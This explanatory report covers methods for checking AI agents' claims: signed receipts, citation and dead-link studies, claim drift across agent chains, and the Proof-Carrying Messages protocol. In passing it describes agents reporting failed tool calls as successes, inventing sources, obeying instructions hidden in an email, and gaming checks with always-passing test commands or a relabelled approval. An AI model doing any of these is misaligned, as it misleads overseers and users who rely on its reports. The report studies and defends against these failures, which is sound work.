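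On 250 prepared replies, this check was right 93.2% of the time, compared with about 87% for each of two language models used as judges. It took 18 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. On 60 replies from agents using live tools, it caught 25 of the 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest replies. Its accuracy fell to 77%, below the 80% that one of the judge models reached. Most of the false alarms were replies reporting that an action had failed, and the rest came from tool names the software didn't recognize. Maxwell both built the system and designed the tests, so the live result is the better guide to what new users should expect.

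### What a receipt proves about the 14.2 GWh

Suppose the company did adopt Sello. Its server signs a receipt for the page, witnesses sign the log's root, and a second receipt ties the figure to the words "14.2 GWh at owned sites in 2025". A checker can be confident that the company's server sent exactly those bytes in response to the agent's request.

The figure may still be wrong. If a miscalibrated meter produced it, the server has signed an accurate record of a false number. Maxwell likewise notes that a dishonest tool server's false answers get valid receipts. Of the claims that Basu's system rated "Fully Verified", 1.3% were false, mostly because the tool's output was wrong.

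The agents may also have misread a correct page. The receipt is equally valid whether the final profile says "at its owned sites" or leaves those words out. But with a saved copy of the page, the receipt helps establish who made the mistake. The company can't later claim that its page gave a total for all sites, and the operator can't blame the page for the missing qualifier.

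## Checking that a cited source exists and supports the claim

Most readers of an AI product's answer have only a link at the end of a sentence, with no receipt to check. The link is just the agent's own statement that a source supports the sentence, and that statement has to pass five tests.

| Test | A citation in the energy profile that fails it |
|---|---|
| The reference exists | The writing agent cites the company's "Electricity Report 2025", which the company never published |
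| The address opens | The company has moved its website, and the old address returns an error |
| The page is on the subject | The link opens the company's home page, which doesn't mention electricity |
| The passage supports the claim | The page gives 14.2 GWh for owned sites, and the profile gives it for the whole company |
| Nothing omitted reverses the claim | The profile correctly says "14.2 GWh at owned sites in 2025", but a footnote on the page says that the figures stop in September |

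A program can largely perform the first three tests, but the fourth requires comparing two texts. Wang and colleagues call a statement that derives from the source but fails the fourth test an "attributable hallucination".

The fifth check is easy to skip, because a checker who has found a matching sentence has little reason to read on. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* They took short extracts that agents had copied from web pages and asked a model whether the whole page supported each one. The model judged 3.8% of the extracts unsupported in one system and 6.4% in another.

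A citation can pass all five tests and still be a poor choice. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the user's purpose. For a medical claim, that depends on the study's design, its age and the patients it covered. The tests also don't show whether the agent used the page it cites. Checking that requires the removal experiments described earlier.

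### How a checker tests a claim

The usual procedure goes back to three projects from 2023. AIS ("Attributable to Identified Sources") set the standard that a reader should be able to verify a model's statement against an independent source. FActScore split long texts into single facts and checked each one. ALCE was the first benchmark to test the citations that models place in their own answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that even the best models lacked complete support half the time on one of ALCE's question sets. Newer tests have replaced these results, but Hirsch and colleagues still use citation recall, a measure they trace to ALCE. It is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources.

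Suppose the profile says, "The company runs 12 sites and used 14.2 GWh of electricity in 2025, less than the year before." The checker first splits this into three claims, about the number of sites, the electricity used and the change since 2024. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the third becomes "The company used less electricity in 2025 than in 2024." Splitting can cause errors. Careless splitting might turn "14.2 GWh at owned sites" into "The company used 14.2 GWh" and "The company owns sites", and the checker might then reject a correct sentence. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by checking whole sentences, but then one unsupported detail makes the whole sentence fail.

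Next, the checker looks for the relevant passage. In Hirsch and colleagues' method, a model copies every passage that might support the sentence, and ordinary software confirms that each one appears word for word in the source. This catches quotations the model has invented. If the model hasn't produced usable passages after several attempts, the software drops the sentence from the results, so the published scores may leave out some of the hardest cases.

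The third step is the entailment check, which tests whether the claim must be true if the passage is. The check can use either a small classifier trained on pairs of sentences or a model judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions for the verdict. Judges seem to match people's judgments better. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, CiteEval, whose own automatic measure had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, compared with 0.22 for an older measure that used a classifier. But judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or text like their own.

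A person reviews doubtful cases, such as claims on which two judges disagree or where a mistake would have serious consequences. People don't always agree either. When pairs of graduate students labelled 50 sentences for Hirsch and colleagues, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third student settled the disputes.

### How often the cited address exists

A program can't look up whether a web page ever existed, so it starts by requesting the address. Rao and colleagues counted an address as dead if it returned an error or didn't respond. They then searched for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they called the address stale, meaning a real page had disappeared. If it had no copy, they called the address hallucinated.

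They applied this to answers that ten models and research agents had given to the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for long cited reports. The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but its counts for the ten add up to 23,269, so the larger number presumably includes systems that the team left out of the analysis. These are five of the ten:

| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead and never archived |
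|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The last two columns suggest different remedies. Most of OpenAI deep research's dead links led to pages that had once existed, so a fresher search index would help. None of GPT-4o's dead links did, which suggests that the model was making up addresses rather than copying them from search results.

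Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent web addresses more often than models that run a single search (10.7% against 4.8%), but almost three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than six of the eight search models, so the results are stronger evidence about Gemini than about deep-research agents in general.

The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro again, along with two newer models, on a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields. The models gave 168,021 web addresses in total. The share that were dead was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

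These figures depend on what counts as a dead link. Many academic publishers refuse requests from programs, so Rao and colleagues left those refusals out. When they opened 600 unclear addresses in a real browser, 89% belonged to working sites, although a paywall or a block often hid the page. They describe their rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable for dead links. But gaps in the archive inflate the count of invented addresses, because a real page that nobody archived looks invented once it disappears.

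Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program, urlhealth, that tests an address and searches the archive, and let them correct their own citations. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The program doesn't read the page, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a working link to a page unrelated to the claim.

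### How often the source supports the claim

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search could trace every excerpt to its source within the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In its 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Some tools linked to a copy on Yahoo News instead of the original article.

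The test was hard for these tools because users rarely ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt. It mostly measures whether a tool can find and name a source, and the researchers ran each query only once. Later that year, a European Broadcasting Union study of ordinary answers about the news found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's responses and in fewer than 25% of those from the other assistants, ASIS reported.

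SourceCheckup, a system published in 2025 for checking medical answers, tested whether cited sources existed and whether they supported the claims. Rao and colleagues report that the models it covered produced working addresses only 40% to 70% of the time without web access, while models with web search avoided invented addresses. Their own results show that search doesn't solve the problem in general. In SourceCheckup's tests, a working link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had searched the web.

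Support remained the weak point in 2026. A team at the accounting firm PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions from two benchmarks and write cited reports. Software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the page. A model judge then decided whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the eleven commercial models:

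| Model | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and finds relevant pages will overestimate how well the citations support the claims. Newer models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5.

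Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited source supports the claim, and their method probably understates the models' performance. The judge scored each citation separately, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages and cited both could fail twice. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not intended to cover. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures.

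The team also varied how much searching an agent could do. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported only 17% and 58%, though more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

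In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues tested the three research systems that had led DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard in May, using 20 of the benchmark's tasks and GPT-5 mini as the judge. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes by number, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached invented statistics to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality, so a high quality score is weak evidence of good citations.

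A claim without a citation counts as a failure in recall, whereas Onweller and colleagues examined only claims that had one. In a second run of AI-Q on 50 tasks, recall was 64.5%, but 87.6% of the citations it gave were relevant to their claims. Rao and colleagues note that systems score between 78% and 94% on DeepResearch Bench's own measure of citation accuracy. A percentage for "citation accuracy" therefore means little without its definition, and all of these figures depend on a model judge that makes mistakes.

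### What the checker's own errors do

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims in a report lack support, and a checker catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the supported claims.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged claims, or 32%, are unsupported. Supported claims are so common that the 10% wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of unsupported claims correctly flagged. An operator who deleted every flagged claim would remove 95 supported claims along with the 45 unsupported ones. However, only 0.6% of the claims that pass are unsupported, compared with 5% before the check.

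This makes the checker useful for deciding what a person should read. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes per sentence. At that speed, reviewing the 140 flagged claims takes 23 hours, and reviewing all 1,000 takes 167. The five bad claims that passed are harder to find. A person who also read 100 randomly chosen claims from the 860 that passed would have about a 54% chance of seeing none of the five.

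A second checker can reduce false alarms. If the operator acts only when both checkers flag a claim, and their errors are independent, the number of good claims flagged falls from 95 to about 10, while the number of bad claims missed rises from 5 to about 10. Two checkers that run on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

The result also depends on how many claims were unsupported to begin with. If 400 of the 1,000 are unsupported, as in some of the tests above, the same checker flags 420, and 86% of those flags are correct. But 40 of the 580 claims that pass, or 7%, are unsupported. So a claim that passes is less likely to be supported if it came from a careless agent than from a careful one.

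Checker errors distort benchmark scores in a similar way. In the first example, the checker flags 14% of the claims although only 5% are bad. If p is the true share of bad claims, the flagged share is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so p = (flagged share − 0.1) / 0.8. For 14%, this gives 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. A judge with these error rates makes good models look worse and bad ones look slightly better. If Onweller and colleagues' judge had them, the true failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 16.5% rather than the measured 23.2%, and that of GPT-5 Mini would be 63.9% rather than 61.1%.

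The correction works only if the error rates are known, and there is little evidence on them. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge on 50 to 100 verdicts that people had reviewed, too few to estimate its error rates to within a few percentage points. Hirsch and colleagues compared their judge's labels with people's on 50 sentences. There were six possible labels, and the judge and the people chose the same one for 38 sentences. Some of the disagreements may be about the type of error rather than whether there was one. Error rates can also be higher on real cases. CiteAudit, a detector of fabricated references that Rao and colleagues mention, was 97% accurate on generated test cases but 90% accurate on real ones.

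### When the cited page changes or disappears

A citation that passes every check today may fail next year because web links gradually stop leading to the cited material, a problem known as link rot. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found that more than 70% of the web addresses in the Harvard Law Review, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the material cited. The Pew Research Center found that a quarter of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 had disappeared.

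When a cited page has been deleted, the checker gets an error and knows that the evidence is missing. If the page has changed instead, it opens normally, and the checker may reject an accurate citation or approve a careless one. For example, an agent's profile of a company might give a warehouse total for 2025 that doesn't match the company page it cites. If the company later adds its rented warehouses to the page and the new total happens to match the profile, the checker will approve a number that the agent had no basis for when it wrote it.

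Public archives can help with both problems. A copy from any date shows that an address once worked, which is all Rao and colleagues needed. To test support, the checker has to know what the page said when the agent read it. If archived copies from shortly before and shortly after that day both contain "14.2 GWh at owned sites", the agent very probably saw the same words. If the nearest copy is eight months older, it shows little. Archives also miss many pages, especially those behind a login or a paywall, and a site may send an archive's software a different version of a page than it sends an agent.

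The best evidence of what a source said is a copy that the runtime saved when the agent read it. Hirsch and colleagues took their source texts from the systems' logs instead of fetching the pages again, which also avoided paywalls and pages that load differently for different programs. Onweller and colleagues fetched each page again after the agent had finished, so some of the failures they counted may come from the second visit rather than from the agent. A reader would still have to trust the operator's saved copy. When an agent cites a page for an important claim, it can ask a public archive to save the page. If the site allows archiving, this gives the reader a dated copy that the operator can't edit.

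## How claims change as agents pass them on

Comparing the finished energy profile with the company's page shows that the words "at owned sites" were lost, but it doesn't show how often agents lose such words or what would stop them. Researchers study these questions with chains of agents, each writing a new version of the previous agent's text, as in the game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) warned that biases too small to notice in one output could grow over repeated retelling. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that longer chains distorted them more. More recent experiments follow individual claims, and one tests whether a record of sources protects the claims from distortion.

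### Five agents in a row

Cao and Dou describe that experiment in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took their claims from FEVER, a collection of 185,445 statements for testing fact-checkers against Wikipedia. They used only claims labeled "not enough info", meaning that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. They don't say how many claims they used, but their percentages would fit 500 claims, each run three times.

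Each claim passed through five agents. Each agent was a fresh call to a model, asked to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one. No agent received new evidence, so an ideal chain would deliver the claim unchanged and still unsupported. The models were Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Some chains used one model for all five steps, while the mixed chain always ran in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite.

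Cao and Dou ran every chain in two ways. In the text-only version, an agent received the previous agent's text and returned a summary. In the other version, the agent received a record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history, and returned the claim and the record as structured data.

An entailment classifier then compared each output with the original claim in both directions. This gives five outcomes, shown here for the claim "The company used 14.2 GWh at its owned sites in 2025":

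| Outcome | Output entails original? | Original entails output? | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | "In 2025, the company's owned sites used 14.2 GWh." |
| Expanded | Yes | No | "The company used 14.2 GWh at its owned sites in 2025, about average for the sector." |
| Contracted | No | Yes | "The company used electricity at its owned sites in 2025." |
| Drifted or lost | No | No | "The company used 14.2 GWh in 2025." |
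| Contradicted | The two conflict | Not considered | "The company used 17.6 GWh at its owned sites in 2025." |

Dropping "at owned sites" belongs under "drifted or lost", although it looks like a contraction, because neither the original nor the shortened claim entails the other. A classifier could easily get this case wrong. Cao and Dou's classifier counts a claim as entailed at a probability of 0.30 or higher, which is lenient. They chose that threshold because it agreed best with 145 labels that a model had proposed and a person had corrected, but they don't report how closely it agreed. The difference between the two versions is therefore more dependable than the percentages themselves.

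These are the results after the fifth agent:

| Outcome | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed, text only | Mixed, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

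Cao and Dou also split each output into small factual units and counted those that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported. In the mixed chain, these units made up an average of 59% of the final output when agents passed only text, compared with 3% when they passed the record.

The text-only claims changed more at some steps than at others. In the one-model chains, the first rewrite reduced equivalence by 25 percentage points, two thirds of the total loss, and the fifth reduced it by 1.3. In the mixed chain, 79% of claims were still equivalent after three agents, and then Mistral's step reduced the figure to 42%. One poor summariser may account for much of the damage, so this doesn't show that mixing models is harmful. The order of the models never varied, and Cao and Dou publish the one-model results only as an average over the five models. The word "verified" in the task may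 also have encouraged changes, since a model might correct a claim it thinks is false.

### Whether the record helped or only the copying

The two versions of the experiment differ in the agents' task as well as in the record. An agent with text only had to summarise, while an agent with the record had to fill in a claim field, which is easiest to do by copying the input text. The results with the record look like copying, since every output of the first three agents in the mixed chain was equivalent to the original, and the average distance in meaning was 0.000, compared with 0.057 for the third agent with text only.

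Cao and Dou leave testing the parts of the record separately to future work. They had no control in which the form contained only a claim field. If claims survived equally well in that form, it would show that recording the source, evidence and history did not help preserve the wording.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) comes close to this control. Zeng passed briefs containing twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and budgets, through six agents and varied the message format. With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, JSON messages kept 99.8% of the facts. Prose messages kept all of them when the prompt told agents to convey every fact and repeat numbers and names exactly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prose with the same instruction kept 82% and JSON about 75%. None of these messages carried the kind of record that Cao and Dou used, so an instruction to copy can preserve claims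 without one. However, Zeng didn't test unsupported claims, and the study has a single author, who used the strong model both to pass on the messages and to grade them.

If copying explains most of the gain, a simpler approach is to have the runtime attach the claim's original wording to each message, without involving a model. But copying only works when an agent passes a claim on intact. A lead agent that merges five reports has to write new sentences, and Cao and Dou's chains don't include that step.

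Copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway through the weak model's chains, and the wrong name was still there three agents later in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Similarly, an unsupported FEVER claim is still unsupported after being copied perfectly. The record's support status is the only part of the message that would show the next agent this, so it matters how often the record survives.

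### How many records survived all five steps

In the mixed chain, 99.93% of the last agent's outputs passed all five checks on the record. Each check compares an agent's output only with what that agent received, so this figure doesn't measure preservation across the whole chain. For example, if Mistral changes a source and Granite copies the changed version, Granite passes.

Cao and Dou point this out themselves and don't report how many chains passed every step. Their step rates do set limits on that number, which the following calculation derives. These are the shares of outputs that failed at each step:

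| Step | One model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.49% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.68% | 0% |
| 3 | 8.08% | 0.33% |
| 4 | 6.43% | 35.40% |
| 5 | 8.55% | 0.07% |
| Sum of failures | 48.23% | 35.80% |
| Largest failure | 15.68% | 35.40% |

In the worst case, no chain fails more than one step, and the share that passes every step is 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure rates. In the best case, the failures overlap as much as possible, and the share is 100% minus the highest failure rate of any single step.

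For the mixed chain, this puts the share of records that passed every step between 64.2% and 64.6%. The range is narrow because nearly all the failures happened at Mistral's step. About a third of the records failed at some step, although the last step looks almost perfect on its own.

The share of one-model chains that passed every step is between 51.8% and 84.3%. If failures at different steps were independent, it would be about 60%, the product of the five pass rates. They probably aren't independent, since a model that mishandles a field once is likely to do so again. If a single model caused all the failures, only its fifth of the chains would be affected, and at least 80% would have passed every step. The published averages aren't enough to determine the actual share.

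A failure can also mean anything from a lost source to invalid JSON, and Cao and Dou publish one combined rate for all failures. At Mistral's step, 95.8% of the claims kept their meaning, but only 64.6% of the records passed. A reader who saw only the final claims would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the records.

### Agents that revise earlier answers

In many systems, later agents are supposed to improve a text rather than repeat it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so a later agent, unlike those in Cao and Dou's chains, could restore a detail that the agent before it had dropped.

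Software split each answer into claims, then used reference facts and a model judge to give the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In the three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Both can fall because an agent can get rid of an invented claim either by correcting it or by writing less. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers and found that agents corrected a claim in 35.2% of cases, made a doubtful claim less doubtful in 19.4%, and deleted a claim in 11.4%. Agents left an unsupported claim unchanged in 21.3% of cases and made one worse in 7.3%. In 3.8%, they distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim.

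The size of the improvement is doubtful, because the order of the models seems to have been fixed in the main experiment. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers, 0.417564, is exactly the mean of the two scores reported for first agents. The average for LLaMA-3-70B, 0.272413, is exactly the third agent's score. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the difference between the two models.

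A separate test of all six orders supports this suspicion. The final hallucination score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA last, but 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Accuracy with GPT-5.3 last stayed at about 0.79, the same as for a single agent. Revision still seems to reduce hallucination, since a single agent's hallucination score was 0.417, but the loss of accuracy may be due more to LLaMA than to the length of the chain. In other systems too, a developer who tracks only unsupported claims will reward an agent for deleting true ones.

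### Tests with stronger models

Cao and Dou's models are far less capable than the best current ones, so their figures for text-only chains may be too pessimistic. In Zeng's experiment, the strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six agents in every format, including unrestricted prose. Adding a small analysis task at each step made the messages 24% to 53% longer but had little effect on how much of the information survived.

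Passing on a complete brief is an easy task, though. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models real documents from 52 professions and asked them to make an edit and then undo it, ten times. A perfect model would end up with the original document. Each of the 20 steps was a separate session that received only the latest version. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better, since the share of content that OpenAI's models preserved had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% within sixteen months.

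About 80% of the damage in these runs came from a few steps that each lowered the score by ten points or more, between long stretches with almost no errors. Short tests also predicted final scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two steps (91.5 and 91.1) but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. Laban and colleagues tested document editing rather than the passing of claims, but a developer who checks only the first hand-over or two could be misled in the same way.

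*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied a task closer to a sub-agent's report. Agents explored 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds with its whole history in view. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models, including gpt-6.1-sol, learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

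Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. The length of the notes mattered less, because 300 characters were enough to state all the rules of any world. When each writer could read the full record of earlier rounds instead of just the last note, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. Telling the writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open changed little.

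That last result seems to conflict with Cao and Dou's, but the tasks differ. Cao and Dou's agents received a finished claim and could copy it into a field. Liu's agents had to work out a rule over several rounds, and a ledger can't preserve a rule that its writer hasn't found yet. Together, the experiments suggest that strong models copy well and lose information mainly when they have to condense or transform it, as sub-agents usually must.

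### How acceptable rewordings add up

The energy figure could lose its qualifier without any agent making an obvious mistake:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| "14.2 GWh at owned sites" | Nothing yet, since this is the page's wording |
| "14.2 GWh at its own sites" | "Own" could mean ownership or mere emphasis |
| "14.2 GWh at its sites" | An agent took the word for emphasis and cut it |
| "14.2 GWh across its sites" | The figure now seems to cover every site |
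| "The company used 14.2 GWh" | The sites have disappeared |

If each version of a claim strictly entailed the next, the source page would entail the last version. But real checkers accept small differences, and these accumulate. Suppose a checker accepts any figure within 5% of the previous one. Five agents could then turn 14.2 GWh into 14.2 × 1.05⁵ = 18.1 GWh without the checker rejecting any step. Cao and Dou avoided this problem by measuring every change against the original claim.

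Agents can also drop a qualifier in a single step, as the lead agent did in its brief. They seem especially likely to drop limiting phrases. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied notes such as "for the coordinator only" and hedges such as "not confirmed" in 36 scenarios from offices, clinics and similar settings. They scored the phrases' survival from 0 (gone) to 1 (intact). In summaries without a length limit, the phrases scored about 0.80. With a 25-word limit, the score fell to about 0.57, while the facts the next agent needed for its task survived almost completely.

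The study is about privacy. Its restrictions limit who may see a detail, while a phrase like "at owned sites" limits what a figure covers, but both are easy to cut. Wang, Goyal and colleagues also found that downstream agents disclosed private details in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, after a vague hint such as "use discretion", but in under 15% after an explicit ban. By analogy, "owned sites only, not a company total" might protect the figure better than two words in brackets.

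A similar problem occurs when an agent's uncertainty isn't passed on with its claim. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that is undecided between several answers has to pass on just one, which the next agent treats as settled. If the search sub-agent had been unsure whether 14.2 GWh covered all sites, the writing agent would have received the same number with no sign of that doubt.

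An agent at the end of the chain can't recover such information by thinking further. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) separates two ways to improve a decision based on other agents' reports. A coordinator can reason better about the reports it has, but their contents limit how much this can help. To improve the decision beyond that limit, it needs a different report or another look at the source. However many times the writing agent reread "Electricity use, 2025: 14.2 GWh", it could learn about the rented warehouses only from the sub-agent's report or the company's page.

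## Messages whose claims the receiving agent can check

Receipts and citation checks mostly help a person who reviews an agent's work afterwards, but an agent that receives a claim has to decide immediately whether to act on it. In Ghosh's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A tells B that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from api.example.com. B has only A's word for any of this. A may have reported a failed tool call as a success, or it may be following instructions that an attacker hid in an email.

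### What the sender's signature proves

A signed A2A Agent Card protects only the agent's published description of itself, and the messages the agent sends later remain unsigned. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to one framework for building agents, someone who tampered with an unsigned card could redirect requests to another host or remove a login requirement. The client checks the signature by converting the card to a fixed form and using a key from a published set, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. In AG2, developers have to switch on signing and checking separately.

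Under the internet standard RFC 9421, the sender of a web request can also sign the message itself, by signing a hash of the request's body along with its method and address. If B also enforces a time limit and records the one-time number in each request, it can confirm that someone with A's key recently sent exactly this text to B, and it can detect most replays of old requests.

Without signature checks, anyone could request a refund in A's name. But A's signed message includes the claim "the tests passed", and the signature is just as valid if A is mistaken and the tests failed.

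### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), dates from October 2026. It borrows its name from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe and the recipient runs a small checker. In PCM, the "proof" consists of log records that someone other than the sender wrote. The refund request would go through six steps:

1. Before each tool call, A asks a separate service, the signer, for permission. The signer applies its policy, asks a person if the policy requires it, and records the decision in a Merkle log that A cannot write to.
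2. For important calls, a program called an executor does the work in A's place and reports the result to the signer, which logs it.
3. A chooses the log records that back each claim in its message. The signer supplies them with inclusion proofs and a signed root of the log.
4. The signer confirms that the message names A as the sender, adds the time and a one-time number, and signs everything, including the evidence. It does not check the claims.
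5. B's software checks the signature, the proofs and the records offline, using a public key for the signer that B obtained in advance. It also rejects messages it has already seen.
6. The software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

The log stores a keyed hash of each call's arguments instead of the arguments themselves, so A can reveal the arguments of the calls it cites while keeping those of its other calls private.

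A claim is proven if a record that A did not write shows exactly what the claim states. It is unproven if A sent no evidence, if the only evidence is A's own report, or if the record shows less than the claim states. It fails if the evidence doesn't pass the checks, if no record matches, or if the claim itself is malformed. B rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If none fails but at least one is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat each unproven claim as the sender's word.

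Ghosh's demonstration shows how small changes to the refund request affect the verdict:

| What A sends | B's verdict |
|---|---|
| A request for $120, with evidence of Alice's approval | Accept |
| The same request, plus "the tests passed" without evidence | Accept-unproven |
| The approval with one altered hash | Reject |
| A request for $500, citing the same approval | Reject |

A middle verdict, accept-unproven, protects honest senders, who may lack evidence for something that really happened. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 received this verdict.

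### The four types of claim

PCM's first version can check only four types of claim, all about events in the sender's own run:

| Claim | What proves it | What doesn't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | An executor ran exactly the named test command, and it succeeded | A command written so that it always reports success |
| A host was reached | A network monitor saw a connection, or an executor's web request succeeded | An attempt to connect |
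| A file was written | An executor wrote exactly these bytes to this path | A record of different content at the same path |
| A person approved a call | Linked records of the call, the question put to the person and the answer | An approval of a different call |

The protocol depends on the difference between self-reported and attested results. If A runs the tests and tells the signer that they passed, the signer logs this as A's own report, which can never prove a claim. If the executor runs them, the result counts as attested. The signer sets this label according to who reported the result, so A can't upgrade its report by writing "attested" in it.

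Even an attested result can show less than it seems to. Some test commands can be set to run no tests and still report success. Ghosh therefore requires B to check that the command is on B's list of accepted commands.

### How an approval is passed on

Proving that Alice approved the refund is difficult because agents name their own tool calls. A could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", ask Alice to approve it, and then cite her answer as approval of the refund. An early draft of PCM would have accepted this. The published version requires records that link Alice's answer to the question she received and to the call it was about. If B's rules require an approval, the records must also show that the approval covers this request.

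PCM expresses Alice's permission as a grant, which the signer issues only after she approves its exact terms. In the example, A may request refunds for order 81, for no more than $200, until 18:00. A grant from a person can last at most 24 hours.

Suppose Alice also allowed A to pass the permission on. A could then ask the signer for a second grant for agent C, limited to order 81 and $150. C could request $120, but a request for $180 would fail even though Alice's own limit was higher. A could not give C a grant for "up to $100" that left out the order number. C could then refund any order, so PCM counts the missing order number as a widening even though the amount is smaller.

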